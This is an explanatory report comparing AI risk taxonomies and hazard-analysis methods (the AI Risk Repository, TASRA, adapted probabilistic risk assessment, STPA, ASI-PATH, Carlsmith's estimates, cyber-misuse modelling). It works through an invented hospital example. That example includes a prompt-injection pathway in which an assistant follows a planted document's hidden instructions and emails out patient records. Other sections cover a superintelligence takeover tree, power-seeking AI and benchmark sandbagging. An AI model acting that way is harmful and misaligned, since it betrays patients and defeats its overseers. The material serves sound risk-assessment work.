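The Repository's compilers also recorded which subdomains each framework reaches. The average is eight, and no framework reaches all 24. The highest score is 20. Four of the taxonomies from earlier sections score below the average:

| Taxonomy | Subdomains reached | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | 4 | Weapons and cyberattacks; competitive dynamics; governance failure; lack of capability or robustness |
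| Yampolskiy | 4 | Security attacks; fraud and manipulation; AI pursuing its own goals; lack of capability or robustness |
| Chin | 5 | Weapons and cyberattacks; loss of human agency; competitive dynamics; environmental harm; AI pursuing its own goals |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 6 | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; power centralisation; competitive dynamics; governance failure; AI pursuing its own goals |

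None of the four has an entry under discrimination or misinformation, although unfair discrimination appears in 63% of all the frameworks, more than any other subdomain.

These scores are a poor measure of what a tree can cover. TASRA has six types, so it can't score higher than six if each type counts as one entry and each entry goes into one subdomain. The compilers also seem to have missed much of what is in its stories. They cite it for terrorism, laboratory leaks, addictive products, and companies that tolerate pollution or mental illness in pursuit of profit. But in those stories the production web also puts almost everyone out of work and the email assistant manipulates its users, and the compilers have no TASRA entries under employment or overreliance.

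A fairer test is to take subdomains that few frameworks mention and look for a leaf that could hold them. TASRA has room for three such subdomains. Unequal performance across groups, as in the triage model, appears in 16% of frameworks and belongs under "worse than expected". The loss of a shared sense of reality, also in 16%, could belong under diffusion of responsibility, because it could result from many companies personalising what people read. Many of the risks from interacting AI agents, a subdomain that appears in only 7%, could also belong there.

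Only two frameworks mention the welfare and rights of AI systems, fewer than for any other subdomain. If AI systems can suffer, mistreating them on a large scale might be a serious harm. But TASRA's top event is harm to society, so this harm belongs in the tree only if AI systems count as members of society, and none of the five questions settles that. The tree also leaves out the many catalogued harms that affect one person at a time, unless they become widespread. Checking that every branch has a "yes" and a "no" can't reveal such omissions, because they result from how the top event is defined, before the first question.

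Finding a leaf for a known risk is also much easier than using the tree to discover the risk. Suppose the triage company had gone through TASRA before releasing its model. At "worse than expected", its staff would have asked how the product might turn out to be dangerous, and they might have thought of software crashes or stolen records. The label would not have directed them to elderly patients with sepsis. The Repository's list includes "unequal performance across groups", which would at least have prompted them to compare the model's accuracy for older and younger patients.

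A top-down tree is sometimes better than a catalogue at prompting people to consider a risk. Anyone who answers "no" to TASRA's first question has to think about systems from different makers acting together. TASRA didn't discover this risk, but its first question gave it a prominent place while the Repository's original 23 subdomains had no category for it. The Repository's compilers added "multi-agent risks" later. The five frameworks with entries in that category are all among the last 14 of the 74 on the compilers' list, and TASRA isn't one of them, even though it includes the production web. If the compilers didn't go back over the earlier frameworks when they added the category, the true share of frameworks that cover multi-agent risks is higher than the recorded 7%.

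A developer could use both by taking each leaf of the tree in turn and searching the catalogue for examples that belong there, but few seem to do anything so thorough. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that systematic taxonomies are increasingly available, yet most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A developer using TASRA could truthfully say that its analysis has a place for every large-scale crime, because the tree has a leaf called "criminal weaponization", even if nobody at the company had considered that criminals might clone a voice.

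## How are the hazards of a particular AI system broken down?

A category such as "criminal weaponization" applies to every AI product, so a developer can't use it to list the ways a particular product might do harm. Engineers usually build such a list from a system's parts. For an electricity grid, they diagram the generators, lines and breakers, find out how often each fails and combine the figures. AI models don't divide neatly into such parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares assessing them to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

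Mylius (2025) reports in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that the leading developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still described the use of established safety methods on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) as "comparatively limited".

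Wisakanto and colleagues propose starting from an AI system's features, such as what it can do and what it has access to. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the people, organisations and programs that are supposed to keep the system safe.

### Features instead of parts

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace commonly use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely and how severe many possible accidents are, with tools such as fault trees and event trees. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt this method by replacing the list of components with a list of "aspects", which fall into four categories.

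| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Deductive reasoning, situational awareness, using software tools |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | Life sciences, software engineering |
| Affordances | What its surroundings allow it to do | Access to tools, speed and scale |
| Impact domains | Who or what could suffer | Individuals' privacy, social cohesion, ecosystems |

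The categories divide into ten groups, then into about 60 aspects, then into clusters of hazards, and finally into individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues aim for comprehensive coverage only at the upper levels. The individual hazards are examples, and assessors have to add others that suit the system they are assessing. For example, they might start with phishing, which is listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques, and add a version in which an AI system writes a message tailored to one victim. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend searching the AI Risk Repository, so their method combines a top-down tree with a catalogue.

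This hierarchy is a classification tree of system features and places where harm could occur, not of the harms themselves. Its categories can overlap because Wisakanto and colleagues care more about finding hazards than counting them. They prefer breadth to depth because they think "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

### From a feature to a hazard

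Suppose the hospitals that use the triage model also buy an AI assistant that answers staff questions by searching a document store. The assistant adds new documents to the store by itself, an ability Wisakanto and colleagues call "autonomous data management". Assessors can examine this ability in three ways.

Bottleneck analysis holds every other aspect fixed and sets this one to the highest level plausible for the product, to find the point at which a new kind of harm becomes possible. At that level, the assistant might import documents from the internet without asking anyone, and an outsider could plant a misleading one. This harm becomes possible when the assistant goes from importing the hospital's own files to importing other people's.

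Competence-incompetence analysis separates harm that a system causes by succeeding at something unwanted from harm caused by failing at something wanted. The assistant is good at following written instructions but bad at distinguishing a nurse's instructions from those hidden in a document, and the danger comes from this combination. Wisakanto and colleagues consider such combinations an important source of new risks. They also expect competence to cause larger harms than incompetence, although common measures such as accuracy mostly detect incompetence.

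In aspect interaction analysis, assessors look for pairs of aspects that are more dangerous together. An assistant that can only display text might mislead the staff, but one that can also send email might pass patient records to the outsider. Ten groups make 45 pairs, which a team could work through in a few days. Sixty aspects make 1,770 pairs and more than 34,000 sets of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues suggest considering larger combinations only when somebody already knows of or has imagined a threat. This is sensible, but an assessor who checked only pairs might miss the leak of patient records, which needs three things (importing documents, sending email and having access to the records).

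### From the hazard to a harm

The next task is to trace the pathway from the hazard to a harm. Wisakanto and colleagues use a planted document as one of their own examples and divide its pathway into six elements. In the hospital, these would be:

| Element | Hospital assistant |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The assistant imports documents by itself |
| Hazard next to the source | An outsider plants a document containing hidden instructions |
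| Intermediate step | The assistant adds the document to its store |
| Propagation | It retrieves the document for a routine question and follows the instructions |
| Hazard next to the harm | It sends patient records to the outsider |
| Terminal aspect | Individuals' privacy and security |

Assessors can follow the pathway forwards, as in an event tree, or backwards, as in a fault tree. Working backwards from "patient records reach an outsider" might also reveal a cause unrelated to planted documents, such as a stolen password. Fault trees are therefore still useful in this method, but each one covers a single harm and doesn't have to describe the inside of the model.

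Wisakanto and colleagues also list 26 "propagation operators", or ways a harm can spread or grow. They illustrate several with a medical system biased against one group of patients. The bias skews individual diagnoses, and the small harms accumulate over many patients. Other hospitals adopt similar models, so the same group gets worse diagnoses there too. Medical practice then adapts to the software, which makes the bias harder to remove.

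The triage disaster could unfold in the same way. Its fault tree assumed that most hospitals had adopted the model, whereas an assessor using the operators would have to explain how the harm spread. But the operators are only descriptions. Nobody has the data to turn them into equations for most effects on society, and Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to rely on expert judgement.

### Bands and a report card

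Assessors then estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it. For the hospital assistant, suppose the chance that somebody plants a document within a year is 0.5, the chance that the assistant stores it is 0.4, the chance that it later follows the instructions is 0.3, and the chance that the records get out is 0.5. Multiplying these gives 0.03, or 3%. The four probabilities are invented, but red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, could supply evidence for some of them.

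An estimate of 3% looks more precise than the evidence allows, so Wisakanto and colleagues use bands. Each of the main likelihood bands covers a factor of ten, and 3% falls in the band from 1% to 10%. The lowest band is for events rarer than 1 in a trillion, but the next band up goes no lower than 1 in 100 million, so an event with a probability of 1 in a billion falls in neither.

Severity has six levels. A standard table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and its top three rows of likelihood look like this when turned on their side:

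| Severity | Deaths (at least) | Risk level at 10–100% | At 1–10% | At 0.1–1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Severe | 700 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The numbers of deaths come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it (..., 21, 34, 55, 89, 144). Level 1 ends at 21 deaths, level 2 at 21 × 34 = 714, level 3 at 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on, with rounding, so each level is wider than the last. Wisakanto and colleagues justify this by pointing out that AI harms can cascade from a local incident to a global one. That supports widening the levels but not using these particular numbers, which they chose partly for convenience.

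Other harms have equivalent thresholds, such as $10 million of damage for level 1 and $200 million for level 2. If the leak from one hospital costs $20 million, its risk level is 4, which rises to 5 if the same planted document reaches the assistants in every hospital and the cost passes $200 million.

The triage disaster, with thousands of deaths, has a severity of 3. The fault tree gave it a probability of 0.0074, which makes its risk level 5. When the hospitals relied on the developer's test results, the probability rose to 0.0333, which makes the risk level 6. This 4.5-fold increase raises the risk by one level, but an equally large increase from 0.002 to 0.009 wouldn't change the level at all. The levels therefore lose information, which matters if the probabilities are reliable but not much if they are guesses, as they are for most AI risks.

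The results go into a report card, which gives the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the system as a whole. Unlike an average, the highest level isn't lowered by milder scenarios, and it avoids counting overlapping scenarios twice. But it doesn't reflect how many dangerous scenarios there are. Twenty independent scenarios with a 2% chance each have a 33% chance of producing at least one disaster, but their overall risk level is the same as for one of them alone. Readers would have to check a separate table, which counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood.

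When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and revise their estimates, and the report card uses the highest remaining estimate. This is cautious, but a team's result may depend on its most pessimistic member.

There is little evidence so far of how well the method works. Wisakanto and colleagues released it as a spreadsheet in early user testing, with case studies still to come. Risk assessment specialists who reviewed it liked its structured breakdown of scenarios but wanted exercises to calibrate assessors beforehand. In a comparison of assessment methods, Wisakanto and colleagues rate their own approach high for its coverage of threats to society and low for enforcing objectivity. They also acknowledge that a full assessment takes substantial expertise and that its results may not be perfectly reproducible. A useful next test would be to have several teams assess the same system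 separately and compare their report cards.

### Describing a risk before tracing it

Chin also traces pathways, but first describes each risk on the seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional. He applies both methods to six catastrophic risks. Three are cyberattacks, a sudden loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. He chose these because leading laboratories already test their models for the relevant capabilities. He added the other three, a gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk, because they combine the dimensions differently.

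His pathways begin with a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

The dimensions help identify precautions, and a pathway shows where to apply them. The planted document is an intentional harm, for which Chin recommends stronger cybersecurity and customer checks. Customer checks wouldn't stop an outsider who never uses the assistant. Cybersecurity would help, and the pathway suggests applying it where the assistant imports documents.

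Chin recommends traditional risk management for a simple chain of causes and STPA for causes that interact. He draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which minor failures in a complex, tightly connected system can combine in unforeseen ways, even when each component seems to be working. For example, a small disruption to a highly optimised supply chain could lead to a collapse. However, an analyst may discover that a system's causes interact only after choosing a method and studying the system in detail.

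### Control instead of failure

Engineers use STPA on aircraft, cars and railways. It is based on the idea that accidents happen when nobody enforces a necessary limit on what a system does, whether or not anything has broken. Mylius describes four stages, which an analyst could apply to the triage model.

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst lists the losses that people refuse to accept, in this case avoidable deaths, and then the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. The hazard here is "a patient with sepsis waits too long for treatment", not the flawed triage model, though the model would be a hazard in the ordinary sense. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that patients with sepsis must not wait too long for treatment.

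**The control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back to them. Controllers can be people, organisations or computer programs. A simple version for the hospital case has four:

| Controller | What it controls | A control action | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The developer and the hospitals | Orders the model's withdrawal | Incident reports |
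| Developer | The model | Releases an update | Usage logs, complaints |
| Hospital | Its clinicians | Tells staff to follow the scores | Death records, staff concerns |
| Clinician | The order of treatment | Moves a patient up the queue | Symptoms, the model's score |

To identify unsafe control actions, the analyst considers four possibilities for each action. The controller might not take it, might take it when doing so is harmful, might take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or might stop it too soon or continue it too long.

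| Action | Not taken | Taken but harmful | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator orders withdrawal | The model stays in use as deaths rise | Hospitals no longer have staff who can do triage without it | The order comes after thousands of deaths | The order ends before the developer fixes the flaw |
| Developer releases an update | The flaw remains | The update lowers the scores of patients with sepsis | The update arrives before staff know how to read the new scores | A trial release ends too soon to reveal problems |
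| Hospital tells staff to follow the scores | Staff ignore correct warnings | Staff follow a low score despite obvious symptoms | The order comes before the hospital has tested the model | The order stays in force after staff report missed cases |
| Clinician moves a patient up the queue | A patient with sepsis waits | A minor case goes ahead of a patient with sepsis | The patient moves up only after organs begin to fail | Not applicable |

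Few of these entries involve a malfunction. The earlier fault tree also couldn't show the risk of withdrawing the model suddenly. Its top event covers only deaths from the flaw, so in that tree withdrawal always prevents the disaster. An analyst who considers whether each control action could itself do harm is more likely to notice that hospitals may have come to depend on the model.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might act unsafely. One common reason is a wrong "process model", the controller's picture of the thing it controls. Suppose 300 hospitals each lose ten extra patients over two years. That makes 3,000 deaths, but each hospital sees only about one extra death every ten weeks. The hospitals report all their deaths to the regulator, which can withdraw the AI model. But the reports don't include the patients' ages or the model's scores, so the regulator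 can't see the pattern and still believes the model is safe.

The loss scenario shows that having someone to collect the reports and someone with the authority to act isn't enough to protect the country, although it would seem to be enough from the fault tree. This leads to the requirement that hospitals report ages and scores along with deaths.

### Does STPA find hazards that other methods miss?

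Mylius tried STPA on a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent used inside the company that developed it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Mylius started with an assumed list of 18 hazards and followed one of them through all four stages. Because the list was assumed, the demonstration can't show how many hazards STPA adds to an existing analysis.

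Mylius reports that STPA identified new technical, human, organisational and operational causes that the safety case would need to address, but he doesn't count them. The sketch was not meant to be a complete analysis, so finding gaps in it is weak evidence for the method. Mylius also accepts that other systematic approaches might have found the same causes. To measure the difference, researchers would have to give the same system to several teams, have some use STPA and others use fault trees or an ordinary workshop, and compare the lists of causes.

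His other evidence comes from outside AI safety. Two Google engineers spent five months, part-time, using STPA to study the reliability of a service. According to the published account, Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if the engineers had found these defects beforehand. That is an impressive result for so little work, although it is easier to judge what would have prevented an incident after it has happened.

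### Harm when every part works

The main argument for STPA is that a system can cause harm even when every component works as specified. A tree of component failures can't represent such harm.

This can happen through feedback, as when the triage company retrains its model on records that the model's own low scores have distorted. Suppose it retrains monthly, and each version detects 5% fewer cases of sepsis in elderly patients than the last. The company tests every version on a fixed set of patients and accepts a drop of up to 10% from the previous version, so every version passes. After 12 months, the model detects only 0.95¹², or 54%, of the cases it detected at first, even though the retraining software and the testers have both done what the company specified.

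Competition can also create hazards. Suppose hospitals choose between rival triage products by comparing average waiting times. Developers can shorten the average by moving many minor cases through quickly while patients with complicated illnesses wait longer. Every product meets its contract, and a developer that refused to prioritize minor cases this way would lose customers. Critch and Russell's production web is the same problem at the scale of an economy.

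STPA deals better with the feedback than with the competition. An analyst who draws the control structure will see that the model's scores affect the records and that the records affect the next model, and would naturally ask whether the company's test would reveal a slow decline. But rival companies don't control one another, so competition appears in the diagram only as a reason for somebody's bad decision. If nobody has authority over the market, the diagram has no controller at the top. For triage products, a regulator could take that role and require hospitals to compare deaths as well as waiting times. It is much less clear who could take it in the production web.

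A basic event in a fault tree doesn't have to be a broken component. The hospital tree already includes a missing reporting system, and an analyst could add "the company's test allows small declines to accumulate". The argument against fault trees is therefore partly about analysts' habits. Analysts who look for failures tend to overlook other hazards, and they can add a faulty specification only if they have already thought of it. But feedback loops expose a limitation of the method itself, because a fault tree can include a loop only after the analyst has cut it.

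### Cost, audit and completeness

Fault trees can require less analysis than STPA. The hospital tree has four basic events, while the STPA table has 16 cells for only four actions, and most of those cells could have several loss scenarios. Mylius's demonstration includes at least 24 control actions, so a team would have at least 96 possibilities to consider before looking for causes. He says a team can manage this work by starting with the worst losses and reusing much of the analysis when the product changes. He also expects language models to take over some of the work because STPA divides it into small, well-defined tasks, though he cites researchers who consider such uses experimental.

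A finished fault tree is also easier to audit than an STPA. A reviewer can recalculate the tree's minimal cut sets and probabilities without first-hand knowledge of hospitals. In STPA, the reviewer can trace each unsafe action to a hazard and a loss, but has to know how the organisations really work to judge whether the control structure is accurate.

Because the analyst assumes the worst surrounding conditions, STPA lists what could lead to a loss but not how likely it is to do so. The table for the hospital case therefore doesn't show whether speeding up the regulator is more urgent than stopping hospitals from adopting the model without tests. Mylius suggests prioritizing actions that could lead to the most serious hazards, but this doesn't help when the actions all lead to the same hazard.

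STPA does not guarantee completeness either. The four possibilities cover every control action in the diagram, but the analyst may have left out an action or a whole organisation. For example, the hospital diagram omits insurers, who might refuse to pay for urgent treatment of patients with low scores.

These weaknesses are a good reason to combine methods. Touzet and colleagues count both fault trees and STPA as ways to build scenarios. They argue that decisions about trade-offs require estimates as well as scenarios, and that estimates alone can't give a full picture of the risk. They also surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks. STPA's safety constraints resemble the guarantees, although these are hard to make for a model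 whose internal logic nobody fully understands.

In the hospital case, an analyst could take the regulator's problem from STPA and add it to the fault tree as F3, "the reports omit ages or scores". It belongs under the same OR gate as F1 (nobody collects reports) and F2 (nobody has authority to withdraw the model). If F3 has a probability of 0.20 (an invented figure) and is independent of the others, the chance that nobody withdraws the model in time rises from 0.37 to 1 − (0.70 × 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.496, and the probability of disaster rises from 0.0074 to 0.0099.

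That is an increase of about a third, but the effect on priorities is larger. Making sure that somebody collects reports would remove 73% of the risk in the original tree but only 44% in the new one, because the reports may still lack the information that the regulator needs.

The monthly retraining is harder to add because no single event in it causes the decline. Even without knowing the probability of the harm, the company could still prevent it by comparing each new version with the first one instead of the previous one.

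## Can probabilities be put on the branches?

The hospital fault tree used invented probabilities. An engineer could replace such figures for a pump with ones based on records of how often similar pumps have failed. No such records exist for an AI catastrophe, because one has never happened. Some analysts have therefore drawn causal trees without probabilities. Others have supplied their own guesses or asked panels of experts for estimates.

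### A tree without numbers

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree called ASI-PATH. It begins with a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. The AI does this repeatedly, a process known as takeoff, until it is significantly more intelligent than humans in every respect. It then gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take over the world. In the tree's top event, the AI uses this advantage to cause a major global catastrophe.

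Barrett and Baum deliberately don't define "major global catastrophe", except to assume that humanity's loss of control isn't one in itself. This top event is too vague by the standards of the fault tree handbooks. Two analysts could agree about every branch and still disagree about whether a superintelligence that confined humanity to one continent had caused a catastrophe.

An AND gate below the top event joins two conditions, and each of these needs three more.

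| Second layer | Third layer (all must hold) |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence gains a decisive advantage | Takeoff to superintelligence is possible; somebody creates a seed AI; containment fails |
| It acts unsafely | People fail to make its goals safe; it doesn't make them safe itself; nothing deters it |

Preventing any one of the six would prevent the catastrophe. Lower in the tree, OR gates list alternatives. For example, somebody could create a seed AI by inventing a new design, by copying a human brain into a computer, or in some other way. Many of the lists end with an "other" branch, which keeps the tree exhaustive. Estimating a probability for such a branch would be very hard, because nobody knows what it contains.

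Even without numbers, ASI-PATH shows how much the result depends on the choice of gates. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either limits on takeoff or containment of the superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they require both a takeoff and a failure to contain the result. If each safeguard had an independent 50% chance of failing, containment would fail 75% of the time with an OR gate and 25% of the time with an AND gate. AND makes more sense, because a contained superintelligence hasn't gained the advantage.

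Elsewhere, Barrett and Baum deliberately leave a gate undecided. Developers could try to give a seed AI safe goals, stable goals, openness to further training, or some other protection. If any one of these four measures is enough, the protection as a whole fails only when all four fail (AND). If the AI needs all of them, the protection fails when any one does (OR). Barrett and Baum don't know which is right, so they label the gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each version a probability. If each measure had an independent 50% chance of failing, the protection as a whole would fail 6% of the time under AND and 94% under OR. Better estimates for the individual measures would help little until researchers knew which gate was right.

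ASI-PATH also borrows from influence diagrams, which use arrows to show how decisions and events affect later events. It includes five decisions: setting up boards to review risky research, encouraging safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining AI systems, and using some AI systems to restrain others. Each decision has a separate arrow to every event it might affect, and its effect can vary between events. For example, a review board might stop a large project that aims to imitate parts of the human brain but have little power over an AI that emerged from the internet. Encouraging safety research has 30 arrows, because the tree covers three approaches to making goals safe, five ways each could fail, and two periods in which the failure could happen.

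None of the arrows in ASI-PATH has a probability. Every event is either true or false, and Barrett and Baum leave assigning probabilities to later work.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made public in 2021 and published in 2022, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether AI systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He assigns a probability to each of his argument's six premises, assuming that the earlier premises are true.

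| Premise | Original estimate |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic position | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| 3. AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does so but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
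| 5. Their power grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| 6. This destroys humanity's long-term potential (an existential catastrophe) | 95% |

Multiplying the estimates gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his premises and put the risk at about 5%. In May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence that the technology will arrive can't explain the whole increase, because making that first premise certain would only bring the product to 7.9%. If he kept the same structure, he must have raised the probability of at least one other premise.

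### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Almost anything looks unlikely once somebody has divided it into enough steps and given each a moderate probability. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". For example, in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

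Treating related premises as independent can give the wrong probability. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that AI will be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises each have an 80% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But because the premises tend to be true together, the correct answer is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%. The analyst could also get this by multiplying 50%, 68% and 76%, the chance of each premise given that the earlier ones are true. These percentages rise because each true premise is evidence that AI is hard to control.

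Small errors in the same direction also build up along a chain. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five estimates, and raising the last to 100%, increases the overall estimate from 5% to almost 13%.

A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. As a fault tree, Carlsmith's argument is a single AND gate with one minimal cut set. If two more independent routes existed and all three had a 5% chance of leading to disaster, the probability of disaster would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

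In principle, the first objection doesn't apply to Carlsmith's calculation, because each of his estimates is conditional on the earlier premises. But it is doubtful that anyone can imagine four surprising things have already happened before judging the fifth. Dependence between the premises can also reduce the risk. For example, a trillion dollars of damage would alarm governments, and their response might make permanent disempowerment less likely.

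Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers the risk from AI systems that seek power. It leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as a pandemic that terrorists engineer with an AI's help, so quoting it as the total risk from AI is a misuse.

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who lists 20 independent routes to disaster and gives each a 5% chance will get a total of 64%, even if most of the routes are far-fetched. A sensible check is to estimate the same outcome again with fewer steps and ask why the answers differ. But this only tests whether a person's guesses are consistent, and consistent guesses can all be wrong.

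### From single guesses to distributions

Some researchers now ask several experts about narrower events over a single year. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed their method on cyberattacks. For deliberate misuse of AI, they divide the risk into four factors:

Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

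Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $10 million. If AI increases the number of groups and the damage by 20% each, and the number of attempts and the success rate by half each, the harm rises to $32.4 million. It more than triples, although no single factor has even doubled. (All these figures are invented.)

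The method has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** The analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. Their example produces 560 combinations, and they discard unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets.
2. **Build a model of each scenario.** They divide the attack into steps until an expert can estimate each one.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** They use past cases, incident reports and expert review.
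4. **Choose indicators of AI capability.** These are usually scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.
5. **Estimate the effect of AI.** Experts judge how each level of capability would change the factors.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer turns them into a range for the total annual harm.

Murray and colleagues tested the expert review in the third step by falsifying three of 12 probabilities before sending them to a reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person.

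In the fifth step, experts imagine an AI that can solve a particular test problem and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They might then estimate the chance that a criminal group with this AI could write a certain kind of malware. They repeat the exercise for about five levels of capability, discuss their answers and revise them. Few people understand both AI and cybersecurity, and one scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also have a language model play five experts with different backgrounds.

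Each expert gives a best guess and a plausible range. To represent the uncertainty about a probability *p*, Murray and colleagues fit a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose height is proportional to:

*p*^(α − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(β − 1)

The numbers α and β determine the shape of a beta distribution, and its average is α / (α + β). With α = 6 and β = 14, for example, the average is 30%, and there is a 90% chance that the probability lies between about 15% and 48%.

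Quantities such as the number of attacks can exceed 1, so they need a different curve. Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, whose average depends on the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

Average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

If an expert thinks there will most likely be 50 attacks, but possibly as few as 20 or as many as 200, the average is 70. The average is higher than the most likely value because the range extends much further above 50 than below it.

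The computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for every factor from these curves, calculates the annual harm and repeats the process many times. If the harm exceeds $1 billion in 10% of the runs, the analysts report a 10% chance of exceeding $1 billion. In each run, all the values come from the same expert's curves. Otherwise the computer might combine one expert's high estimate of attackers' numbers with another's high estimate of their skill, simulating a scenario that neither expert believes in.

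Within each scenario, Murray and colleagues connect the steps with AND and OR gates, much as in a fault tree. They leave out "leak" terms, which represent causes missing from the model. Suppose attackers can get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and each has an independent 20% chance of working. The chance of getting in is then 36%. If other methods together have an independent 5% chance of working, it rises to 39%. This difference is small, but it could be much larger if the analysts have overlooked an important method.

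### What the cyber models found

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware and attacks on infrastructure. They measured AI capability with two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. For the other scenarios, the team relied on simulated experts, and one human expert checked the simulated answers for implausible values.

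In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI systems of the time than with little or no AI. It was significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every problem in both benchmarks. The estimates showed no consistent pattern in whether AI helped amateurs or skilled attackers more, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. Of the 14 stages of an attack, AI seemed to help most with gaining access, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

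These results are what experts, mostly simulated ones, expect AI to do, not counts of attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and say they published them partly so that other experts can pinpoint where they disagree.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and more about highly capable AI than about weaker AI. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the humans, but they often expected AI to increase quantities by much less, and they were more certain of their answers. If the humans are right, the scenarios that depend on simulated experts probably understate the harm.

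Some of the method's other simplifications tend to make the estimates too low. For example, the models don't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks should tempt more people. Suppose it is equally likely that there are 100 attackers with a 1% chance each or 300 attackers with a 5% chance each. Multiplying the averages (200 attackers and 3%) gives six successful attacks. The correct average is eight, because there are more attackers when attacks are easier.

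Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that the method probably underestimates rare but extremely damaging attacks, and is biased towards kinds of attack that have happened before. Benchmark scores could be too low if testers don't try hard enough or if an AI system deliberately performs below its ability (sandbagging). Low scores would cause errors in every scenario, so adding more scenarios wouldn't correct them.

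The method is also limited to certain kinds of harm. Murray and colleagues think it could work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but they don't claim this for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. The harm in Critch and Russell's production web builds up this way, so the first type of harm in TASRA is among the hardest to quantify.

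### Setting a threshold with a Bayesian network

Many AI companies promise extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability level. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises these thresholds for relying on yes-or-no cut-offs and undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". Some companies have used numbers, though the two below are not probabilities of harm. The AI company Magic included a tenfold fall in what it costs expert attackers to find new software flaws. OpenAI's 2023 draft mentioned a doubling of productivity on important hacking tasks, but the company later dropped the figure without a known explanation.

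Jackson and colleagues propose calculating such probabilities with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is something uncertain and each arrow shows an influence. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that influence it. An ordinary fault tree is a special case in which the tables for events above the basic events contain only zeros and ones, because each gate makes its output either certain or impossible once its inputs are known.

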